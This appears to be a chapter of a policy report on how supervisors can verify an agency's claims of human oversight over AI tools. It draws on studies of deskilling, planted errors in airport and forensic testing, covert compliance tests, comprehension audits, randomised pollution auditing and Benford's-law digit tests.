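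A supervisor can sometimes exploit the two incentives by comparing what an organisation tells different audiences. If DETR credits the tool with faster rulings in its award entry but calls it a minor input in its legal filing, the legislature has good reason to ask why the two accounts differ.

### Headcount, computing power, spending and permissions

Chan and colleagues propose several measures of automation that rely less on opinions about how much AI contributed. Four of them use records that AI companies mostly already have.

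*Headcount* is the number and seniority of researchers, broken down by team. A fall may mean that AI has taken over some of the work, but it may also result from a funding squeeze or a change of strategy. Headcount can even rise during automation, because people become more valuable as long as some necessary task still needs them. A company can also lower the figure by reclassifying researchers as product staff, just as firms choose which operations to count in sustainability reports. If the fall is real and output has held up, it is fairly good evidence of dependence, because the people who left would not be immediately available if the AI system failed.

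The *distribution of computing power* shows how much goes to training models, running experiments, serving customers and running models for the company's own staff. Growth in internal use relative to customer use suggests more automation, but customer demand also affects the comparison. If a company uses 10 units internally and 40 for customers, the internal share is 20%. If customer demand grows to 90 units, the share falls to 10%, although staff use AI as much as before. A more efficient model would also lower the internal figure for the same amount of work.

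The result here also depends on the denominator. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing power for its AI research and development to safety work, or about 12% if only AI-driven research counts. Business Today reports that the company calls both estimates conservative and says some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing.

*Capital share* is spending on computing as a percentage of all research and development spending. If a laboratory spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on salaries and other expenses, its capital share is 60%. If the price of computing then rises by half, the same computing costs $90 million out of a total of $130 million, and the capital share rises to 69% even though AI does no more of the researchers' work than before. Larger training runs and wasteful spending on computing also raise the figure.

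*Permission lists* set out which actions AI systems may take, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and what human approval each one needs. They are easy to read, and it is clear when they change. But they do not show how the rules are applied in practice. Managers may grant exceptions freely or approve every request without reviewing it. The lists also do not show how reliable the systems are, so two companies with the same permissions may need very different amounts of supervision.

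Chan and colleagues recommend combining such measures because each has different weaknesses. A rise in capital share is more informative if internal computing has also grown and prices have not. They also note that AI could do nearly all of a company's research while one human task, such as choosing the direction, still limits progress. Automating that task might speed up the research dramatically but barely change the measures. Measures can understate dependence in the same way, because an organisation that uses AI for 5% of its work may come to a halt without it if the other 95% has to wait for that step.

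### Colonoscopies after AI

To measure dependence directly, researchers take the AI away and see how people perform without it. The best-known study of this kind is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The study covered four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it.

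The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI tool arrived with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool, unaided (B) | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the tool, unaided (U) | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the tool, with AI (W) | 734 | 25.3% |

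The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that regular use of AI may weaken doctors' own ability to find adenomas.

The third row gives a reason for caution. Dependence in this study, W − U, is only 2.9 points, which could be due to chance. B − U is 6.0 points, so W − B is −3.1, meaning the doctors found adenomas less often with the tool than before they had it. Perhaps they lost more skill than the tool could replace, but something else may have lowered both later figures. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture. Three months is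 a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, though it may be long enough to form a habit of waiting for the marker.

The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so it cannot show whether detection fell there too. It gives a reason to test for deskilling elsewhere, but a benefits agency could not apply the study's figure to its own staff.

### Programmers learning with AI

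The colonoscopy study concerns skills that people already had. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people acquire a new skill if AI helps them from the start. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each had to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, and afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

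The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults), the skill a person most needs to check AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Because the experiment assigned the assistant at random, it is stronger evidence of causation than the Polish comparison. But its scope is narrower. It covered one library in one short session, with the quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show whether the gap would close after a month on the job. It also measured what people had learned, while an employer may care more about what they can build. Programmers without AI also had to work through more errors on their own, which gave them practice for the kind of question on the quiz.

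How people used the assistant seems to matter. Those who handed over most of the work scored below 40% on average, while those who asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions scored 65% or more. The participants chose these approaches themselves, so the better scorers may have been more curious or more able. Still, the pattern is relevant to DETR's recommendation of its tool for training new staff. New referees may learn more law by asking why a draft cites a particular statute than by only signing it.

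Both studies fit Bainbridge's 1983 argument, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the people in charge stop practising. After studying AI use among its own engineers, Anthropic raised a related question about maintaining technical expertise.

### A periodic unaided exercise

An organisation can run a small version of these tests on itself. DETR could take 200 closed appeals, chosen at random, and give 20 to each of ten referees, half of the files with the tool's draft and half without. It should also choose at random which files include the draft, so that the hard cases do not all end up in one group. Other referees would then judge the rulings without knowing which had AI help. With closed cases, no claimant waits longer or loses money because of the test.

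The difference between the two halves estimates W − U for speed and accuracy. With 100 rulings on each side, the office could detect a fall in accuracy from 94% to 68%, as in Las Vegas, but would easily miss one from 94% to 90%. Ten unaided rulings are far too few to judge an individual referee. If the agency repeated the exercise every year with files of similar difficulty, it could also see whether unaided work was getting worse, without needing a figure from before the tool arrived.

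Testing staff on closed appeals would not show how the office copes with a real outage, when new cases keep arriving and nobody has time to look things up. To test that, the agency would have to switch the tool off for a day or more, with a way to restore it if delays began to hurt claimants. Software companies need a different test, in which a team repairs a fault in AI-written code without AI. A team may fail this test even if it passes one on new code.

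An organisation could rehearse for all of these. If DETR's managers know the date, they can send their most experienced referees, hold practice sessions in the fortnight before, and save old AI drafts to copy from. For a live test, they could also choose a quiet week. Barring saved drafts and choosing the referees at random would prevent some of this. The practice sessions are harder to classify as gaming, because referees who practise writing rulings unaided get better at it. If the office practises every month, the test has achieved its purpose. If it practises only before the test, the result shows how well referees work after two weeks' preparation, which they would not have if the tool failed without warning.

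## Testing reviewers with planted errors and unannounced examinations

Referees who know when a test is coming can practise for it. An agency can prevent this by hiding the test in the referees' ordinary work. It puts a draft ruling it knows to be wrong, such as one that cites a repealed statute, in a referee's queue and records whether the referee rejects it. Such a draft is called a planted error.

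The agency knows which errors it planted, so it can estimate a reviewer's detection rate from the share she catches. It cannot get this from the override rate. It can also estimate her false-alarm rate from the share of known correct cases she flags as wrong.

### Two rates and one index

In the earlier example, a careful reviewer who caught 60% of errors and rejected 2% of correct cases had the same 4.9% override rate as one who rejected cases at random. If each receives 100 planted errors and 1,000 cases known to be correct, the careful reviewer should reject about 60 of the errors and 20 of the correct cases. The random reviewer should reject about 5 of the errors and 49 of the correct cases.

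A supervisor needs both rates, since anyone can catch more errors by rejecting more cases. Psychologists combine the two in an index called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the careful reviewer, d′ is 0.25 − (−2.05), or about 2.3. For the random reviewer, the two terms are equal, so d′ is 0.

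Suppose the careful reviewer becomes more suspicious, and now catches 80% of errors but also rejects 7% of correct cases. Her d′ is still about 2.3. She is no better at telling correct cases from wrong ones, and has only lowered her threshold for rejecting. In 950 correct cases, she now makes about 67 wrong rejections instead of 19. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and d′ doesn't measure harm. Calculating d′ this way also requires assuming that a reviewer's suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct cases and one for wrong ones. An agency should therefore publish the two rates beside d′.

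Detection rates estimated from planted errors are less precise than they look. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for her true detection rate runs from roughly 50% to 70%. An agency needs about 350 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 60% detection rate from a 70% one. A referee who reviews 1,000 drafts a year, 3% of them with a planted error, sees only 30 such errors. If she caught 60% of them, her interval would run from about 42% to 78%. The agency could learn a good deal about an office of 20 such referees by pooling their results, but it should not use the individual results to rank them.

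### Fake bombs, mock evidence and false customers

Airports have tested security officers with planted errors for more than 20 years. In threat image projection, software occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The officer, or screener, presses a button when anything looks suspicious and learns at once whether the threat was fake. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

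Buser and colleagues first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences and not luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 where a screener may have to retrain, and that took 214 images on average. The number rose over time because most screeners came to find nearly all the fakes, so their scores bunched near the top. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that.

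The researchers then compared the screeners' scores for finding fakes with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who were better at finding fakes were also better at finding real items. A score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of passing a covert test by nearly half, which would take a screener from 79% to about 85%. An earlier study at other sites had found this link in one set of data but not in a second, so the larger study adds useful evidence that planted errors measure the ability to find real ones.

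A crime laboratory has fewer cases and needs more elaborate planted ones. In 2015 Peter Stout, head of the Houston Forensic Science Center, began giving staff a test "designed to not look like a test" (Undark, *Rifling Through the Evidence*, 2026). Analysts everywhere take proficiency tests, but they know when they are taking one. In Houston, the test materials arrive the same way as all other evidence (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). Forensic Resources' *The Blind Leading the Blind* explains that managers stand between the analysts and the police or lawyers who send in evidence. This keeps biasing information, such as a suspect's confession, from the analysts and makes it easier to pass off a mock case as real.

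*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the center submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. Some samples tested for false alarms as well as misses. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes 317 blind cases, of which 89 were negative and 228 had one of five known concentrations.

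Reviewers can avoid both misses and false alarms by not giving a definite answer. Houston's firearms examiners completed 51 blind cases by June 2021 with no unsatisfactory results, but they reported "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. A benefits referee could likewise return every doubtful draft for more information. An agency should count such answers separately, because they are neither detections nor false alarms.

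In the third example, outsiders test organisations. International rules against money laundering require anyone who sets up a company for a customer to identify its real owner, since criminals can hide behind untraceable companies. Findley, Nielson and Sharman point out in *Global Shell Games* that countries soon adopted the rules on paper, but compliance depends mainly on the firms that form the companies. So the researchers posed as consultants, emailed thousands of these firms and asked what identity documents the firms required.

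Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*, compare the first round with a second one ten years later.

| Firm's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for uncertified identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

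Among firms that replied, 22% asked for no identification in the first round and about 26% in the second. The pool of firms had changed between rounds, so the increase does not prove that practice got worse, but it makes it hard to argue that practice improved, even though governments had tightened their rules on company ownership.

Findley and colleagues also compared the first-round results with a database of each country's laws. Countries with stricter laws did have more compliant firms, but the laws accounted for only 17% of the variation. The United States was the most important exception. Of the 660 American replies, 274 offered to set up a company without asking for any identification. A customer had to approach about ten firms to get such an offer in the rich countries of the OECD, and more than 25 in the offshore centres that those countries had criticised for secrecy. A supervisor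 who read only the legislation would have ranked some of these countries wrongly.

A covert test can also show what influences the people tested, if the tester varies one detail at random. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) found that firms complied less often when the customer offered to pay extra. Mentioning international law had no significant effect overall, though *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues) found that firms in tax havens did respond to it. DETR could test for automation bias the same way, by planting the same wrong draft with different referees, telling a random half of them that the tool was highly confident, and checking whether that half caught fewer errors.

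### How planted errors fail

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors. Some airport baggage screeners have said they spotted fake threats because the images looked artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this by showing 600 real projected images to 83 screeners. In about one image in six, the fake item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, and screeners found these items more easily. The overall effect was small, since without the odd angles the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%.

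Planted errors taken from the tool's own past mistakes should be harder to recognise than invented ones. The agency has to replace them regularly, because referees talk to each other and the tool's mistakes change with each new version. It should also ask referees to report suspected plants and leave the recognised ones out of the score, as long as it counts how often referees suspect a real case. This takes the time of experienced staff, who could otherwise be deciding appeals.

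A planted item can look genuine and still be too easy to detect. Buser and colleagues found that screeners detected a larger share of projected threats than of real items in covert tests, and they warn that a 90% score does not mean a screener would find 90% of real threats. Some of the difference probably comes from the bags, since the software may place a bomb in a nearly empty tray, whereas a terrorist would presumably choose a full suitcase. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest images, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points.

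In a benefits office, the equivalent mistake would be to plant wrong citations, which a referee can spot at a glance, when the tool's worst fault is overlooking documents. The agency could instead plant errors similar to those referees have missed, in proportion to how often each type occurs. To find those missed errors, it would need a second, thorough review of a random sample of approved rulings, which may cost more than the planting. It would still learn only about the types of error that the second review can find.

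People also miss more errors when errors are rare, an effect well established for visual search. Planted errors therefore also help keep reviewers alert, but this affects the detection rate the agency measures. If 1% of a tool's drafts are wrong and the agency plants enough errors to raise the total to 4%, it measures how well referees detect errors when they see one in every 25 drafts. Their detection rate would probably fall if the planting stopped, so the agency has to keep planting errors at a steady, low level. The airport in Buser's study projected threats onto 2.9% of bags, and a similar share would add about 3% to a referee's caseload.

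Another danger is that reviewers may come to expect only planted errors. Buser and colleagues note that airport screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake threat. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects as well, although these are expensive. The airport in the study used about 1,000 projected images for every covert test.

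Airports can most easily prevent planted errors from harming real people. Once a screener has caught a fake threat, it disappears and the screener examines the real bag again. If DETR altered a real claimant's draft and the referee signed it, the claimant could lose benefits because of a test. Fictional claimants avoid this, but they need a convincing hearing record, employment history and entry in the agency's databases. The agency could also use real files and have its software hold back every planted ruling until someone has restored the correct draft, but that delays a real decision, and a software failure would be serious. Closed cases are safer, but the test only works if referees can't see that a case is closed.

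Deception also burdens the people tested. Findley, Nielson and Sharman obtained clearance from a university ethics board before posing as customers, but their requests still took up honest firms' time. An employer can reduce the deception by telling staff that it plants errors without saying when. Airport screeners, for example, know that the system monitors them.

Finally, managers who answer for the detection rate should not choose the planted errors, because they could make their office look good by choosing easy ones. In Houston, a separate quality division makes the samples. Britain uses an outside contractor, QinetiQ, for threat images, according to the company's own page, *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. When American airports were introducing the technique, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described a system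 that would record each screener's responses for the federal aviation regulator. An outsider who plants errors in benefit appeals would need access to confidential files and enough legal knowledge to write a plausible wrong ruling. Few contractors have both, and the agency would have to pay one every year.

Outside control of the tests doesn't remove the pressure to score well. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. The projection system in Buser's study could not measure false alarms properly, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. A screener under pressure could therefore improve her score by rejecting more bags. In a benefits office, the same behaviour would mean more wrong rejections, so the agency should never attach consequences to the detection rate alone.

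### When surprise works better than an announcement

The economist Edward Lazear (2006) showed in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* that whether a test should be unpredictable depends on how burdensome it is to do what the test rewards. He compared a school exam to speed checks. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep their positions secret, drivers may slow down on every road, or they may decide the risk is too small and slow down nowhere.

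In a simplified example with invented numbers, a draft ruling can go wrong in ten ways, and the agency can test for two of them each month. A referee who fails to check for a tested error suffers a loss worth 10 points, perhaps compulsory training. If the agency keeps its choice secret, each error has a two in ten chance of being tested, so a referee who skips a check loses 2 points on average.

| Effort of making one check | Checks made if the test is secret | Checks made if the agency announces it |
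|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 | 2 |
| 3 points | 0 | 2 |

The secret test is much better in the first row and useless in the second. For schools, Lazear concluded that an announced syllabus can be better for pupils who find learning hard, because they might otherwise give up, while unpredictable questions suit pupils who learn easily.

Referees with a heavy caseload are in the second row. The agency could move them to the first row by giving them fewer cases, or it could test for more kinds of error. With four tests a month, skipping a check would lose a referee 4 points on average, more than the 3 points of effort it saves. If the agency can do neither, announcing a short list of checks will at least get those checks done. The model leaves out referees who check drafts because they care about the claimants, and for them the choice matters less.

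### Comprehension audits

A planted error tests whether a reviewer notices a fault that the tester already knows about. In AI research, the work is often so new that nobody knows which faults to plant. Bodkin and colleagues propose a different examination for companies that use AI to develop AI. Auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it, and if they couldn't, the company would pause any release that depends on that work.

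1. *Selection.* Auditors who have spent some time inside the company choose a "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change in how the company trains a model. They pick some at random, and others because of warning signs such as a sudden rise in output. They then study the code and records without telling the people who did the work.
2. *Short notice.* The contributors hear of the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which must take place too soon for them to learn what they should have known already. If they miss the deadline, the contribution goes on hold until the meeting happens.
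3. *Oral questions.* For up to about 90 minutes, the auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. Contributors may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
4. *Grading.* For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer. The standard is high for design, code and process, and lower for the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does when the whole field cannot. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap is enough for a failure.
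5. *Consequences.* After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the contribution until the team has shown that it understands the work. Repeated failures can cost a unit its authority to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal to a review board, and the result must not count against individual staff.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In the first, a team has built a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best. The team leader explains the design well, but says that the program leaves out any test run that stops early, when the code actually fills in the missing scores with typical values. A version with an unfinished run could therefore be promoted, and nobody in the room knows whether that has happened. The team fails, although a person had reviewed every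 change to the code.

In the second case, an engineer has discarded a strange result after repeating the test and can't justify doing so. She knows exactly what she did and which explanations remain open, so the team passes with a recommendation to be more rigorous. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to measure understanding, but it means a pass doesn't guarantee good work.

### How many audits are enough

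The required number of audits follows from a short calculation. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail. One audit chosen at random finds no failure with probability 1 − f, and n independent audits all find none with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a probability P of finding at least one failure, (1 − f)ⁿ must be no larger than 1 − P, which gives

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f), rounded up

With f = 25% and P = 99%, the result is just over 16, so the company needs 17 audits.

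| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers are small because the audits only have to find one failure, not estimate how common failures are. Passing all 17 audits would be strong evidence against a failure rate of 25%, but a company with a rate of 5% would get the same result about 42% of the time. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 70%, 24 audits are needed instead of 17. The projects audited must also be chosen at random, so a company can't fill its quota with ones it knows are in good order.

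### Objections to an untested method

No company has yet used comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to detect gaps in their understanding. The review board could test this by planting a few capable people in meetings about work they had only read up on the day before. If they passed, the audit would be too easy to cram for.

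Auditors may also be reluctant to fail a company that pays them or that can end their access. Bodkin and colleagues argue that someone other than the company should choose the auditors, preferably under a legal mandate. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit outside evaluators, but neither promise covers tests of what staff understand. Without a mandate, companies racing to release new models could weaken the audits or drop them.

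The audits could also make staff take the blame for systems they cannot control. The ban on using results against individuals should help, but colleagues will know whose answers held up the release. Still, some accountability seems useful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

The most basic objection to comprehension audits is that people may not need to understand the work if other AI systems can check it reliably. Some researchers and at least one start-up are pursuing fully automated AI research on that assumption, though they acknowledge that its safety is an open problem. Bodkin and colleagues would require human understanding until someone makes a strong case that it is unnecessary. In ordinary software, wider participation in code review is associated with fewer defects after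 release, which gives their position some indirect support. There is no direct evidence yet that teams able to pass a comprehension audit build safer AI.

A benefits office could try a version that takes much less staff time. A senior referee would pick a few of the previous day's signed rulings at random and ask the referee who signed each one why the claimant did or did not qualify, and which evidence decided it. A referee who has heard many appeals that week may forget the details, so they should be able to consult the hearing record, but not the tool's draft. At 15 minutes a ruling, 17 examinations would take the senior referee a little over four hours, and the referees being examined the same amount in total.

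## Auditors and outside data as checks on the report

Planted errors and oral examinations test the people who do the work. An outside auditor can check the report as a whole, but the organisation under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. New York's hiring law, for example, leaves employers to hire their own auditors. Auditors may therefore lose clients by finding too much fault and gain them through a reputation for leniency.

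### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on the effects of removing this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the experiment hired private firms, whose staff visited three times a year to measure pollution. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure. Despite these rules, auditors were apparently not taking all the readings they reported. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but the full set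 of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and mostly gave them only a formal review.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old system. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
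- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

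Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not know their work could be re-checked. The table compares the two systems. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, and the figures in the last two rows are approximate.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
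| Airborne particles just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |

Readings can cluster just below a limit without fraud, because plants may clean up only as much as the law requires. The re-checks ruled out that explanation under the old system, because 59% of the repeated particle readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that share by about four-fifths.

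Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, mainly because the dirtiest plants released less water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's focus on extreme violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system widened the difference.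 Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Plants under the new system received random assignment, payment from the fund, the higher fee and re-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. The effect of the bonus can be partly separated because it began a year later. Reported pollution at these plants jumped at that point, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, although something else may have changed at the same time. Re-checks may also work by themselves. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, but not at plants under the new one, where they already knew that re-checks were possible.

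Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, re-checks would have to deter auditors from leniency despite the rewards for it. A legislature that adopted only the cheapest part would be trying something the experiment did not test.

They estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. The results might also weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

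To audit AI, several benefits agencies could pay into a common fund. The legislature's audit office would assign auditors by lot and hire a second team to repeat a fifth of their tests. Repeating a test is harder in a benefits office than in a factory, because two lawyers may honestly disagree about a ruling, while two laboratories sampling the same waste pipe should get similar results. The re-checks should therefore start with things that two auditors can count the same way, such as how many drafts referees changed. AI auditors may also need months to learn an agency's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

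Accurate audits would also be useful only if the regulator were willing to act on them. Gujarat's regulator had disconnected utilities at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. New York City's department, by contrast, rarely looked for unreported violations of the hiring law.

### Pollution reports and pollution monitors

Sometimes a supervisor can compare a report with data that the reporting organisation does not control. American plants report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these reports with measurements from the EPA's air monitors. Plants had reported large drops in air emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar reductions.

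A monitor picks up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, as well as from the plants that do report, and its readings change with the wind. A mismatch therefore suggests that the reports from an area are too low in total, but it does not show which plant is responsible. The federal test given in American schools has the same weakness.

A body that deals with the consequences of DETR's rulings would come closest to monitoring it. Suppose DETR reports that referees now catch twice as many wrong drafts, but a court overturns as many of the final rulings as before. The court's figures would be a good reason to examine the claim, but would not disprove it, because claimants might be appealing more often or the drafts might have become worse.

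### The digit test

Where no outside measurement exists, an investigator can look for signs of manipulation in the reported numbers themselves. The usual method relies on Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of real data. The expected share for a first digit d is

share of d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30.1% of the numbers should therefore begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. Steady growth, for example, produces this pattern. An economy that grows by 5% a year needs about 14 years to go from 1 billion to 2 billion, but only about two years to go from 9 billion to 10 billion. The first digit of its size is 1 for 30% of the 47 years it takes to grow from 1 billion to 10 billion.

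When people invent or adjust numbers, the first digits often depart from Benford's law. Under that law, about 301 in 1,000 numbers should begin with 1 and 46 with 9. Harford (2011), in *Look out for No. 1*, describes a manager who must submit receipts for expenses over £20 and so claims many expenses of £18 and £19, which produces too many numbers that begin with 1. An investigator counts the first digits and checks whether they differ from Benford's law by more than chance would explain.

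*Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2011) applied the test to economic statistics that governments had sent to the EU. Among the euro countries, Greece's data deviated most from the expected pattern. Greece had misreported its deficit. In late 2009, its incoming prime minister announced that the deficit was about 12.5% of GDP instead of 3.7%. According to Harford, the Greek figures looked particularly odd for 2000, just before the country joined the euro. But the paper was published after the scandal, and picking out a known offender is easier than finding an unknown one. Belgium's data also looked abnormal, while Italy's, Spain's and Portugal's did not.

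A later study, *Deficit versus social statistics* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2014), compared deficit figures with social security statistics, which governments have less reason to manipulate. The social security statistics fitted Benford's law better in all but one of the 27 member states. The researchers take this as evidence that the test works and that governments widely misreport their deficits. The result is suggestive, but the two kinds of statistics may also have different digit patterns for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

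That possibility matters because honest data can fail the test. *Benford's Law and Macroeconomic Data Quality* (Gonzalez-Garcia and Pastor Campos, 2009) compared test results with the International Monetary Fund's ratings of countries' statistics and concluded that a failed test is not a reliable sign of poor data, since it may result from a sudden structural change in the series. False data can also pass, as the monthly returns reported by the fraudster Bernard Madoff did. *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection* (Diekmann and Jann, 2010) doubts that the test can separate manipulated estimates from honest ones at all.

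Even a moderately accurate test can produce mostly false accusations if few governments cheat. Suppose that three of 27 governments manipulate their figures, and the test catches two of them but also flags 10% of the 24 honest ones. On average, it would wrongly flag 2.4 governments, more than the two it catches.

The test can still help when there is other evidence to compare with the reports. Marchi and Hamilton applied it to toxic release data on chemicals whose monitor readings roughly followed the expected digit pattern, so the plants' reports should have followed it too. The reports on lead and nitric acid did not, and Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were probably not estimating these emissions accurately. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied the same test and found that later reports on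 lead had become more accurate.

The digit test would be useless for most measures of human oversight, because Benford's law suits numbers that range widely, say from dozens to millions. If honest referees take between 10 and 19 minutes to review every draft, all their times begin with 1 and the office fails the test badly. A supervisor would learn more by looking for clusters beside a threshold, like those in Gujarat's pollution reports and New York's exam marks. If an agency requires at least five minutes per draft and most reviews end within seconds of that minimum, the supervisor should find out what referees did during that time.

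### Records that can check a claim of oversight

A benefits agency and the bodies around it already produce records that could confirm or contradict its report. The table shows who would typically hold them.

| Record | What it can check | Likely holder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System log of when staff open, change and approve drafts | Review times and override rates | The agency or its software supplier | The holder decides what the system records |
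| Appeals against final rulings | Errors that referees let through | A court or appeal board | Many people with a wrong ruling never appeal |
| Complaints | Problems that staff did not notice or report | The agency, a regulator or an ombudsman | People may not know where to complain |
| Later outcomes of drafts that referees overturned | Whether the overrides were right | A court or appeal board | Only some of these cases go further |
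| Payroll and caseload records | Whether staff had time for the reported reviews | The finance or personnel office | They do not show how staff used the time |

Who holds a record matters as much as what it contains. An EPA monitor belongs to the regulator, while a log on DETR's own computers is more like a gauge that a factory has installed on its own chimney. The log is still better than an estimate that a manager wrote from memory, particularly if the agency set it up for ordinary technical reasons before anyone used it to judge oversight.

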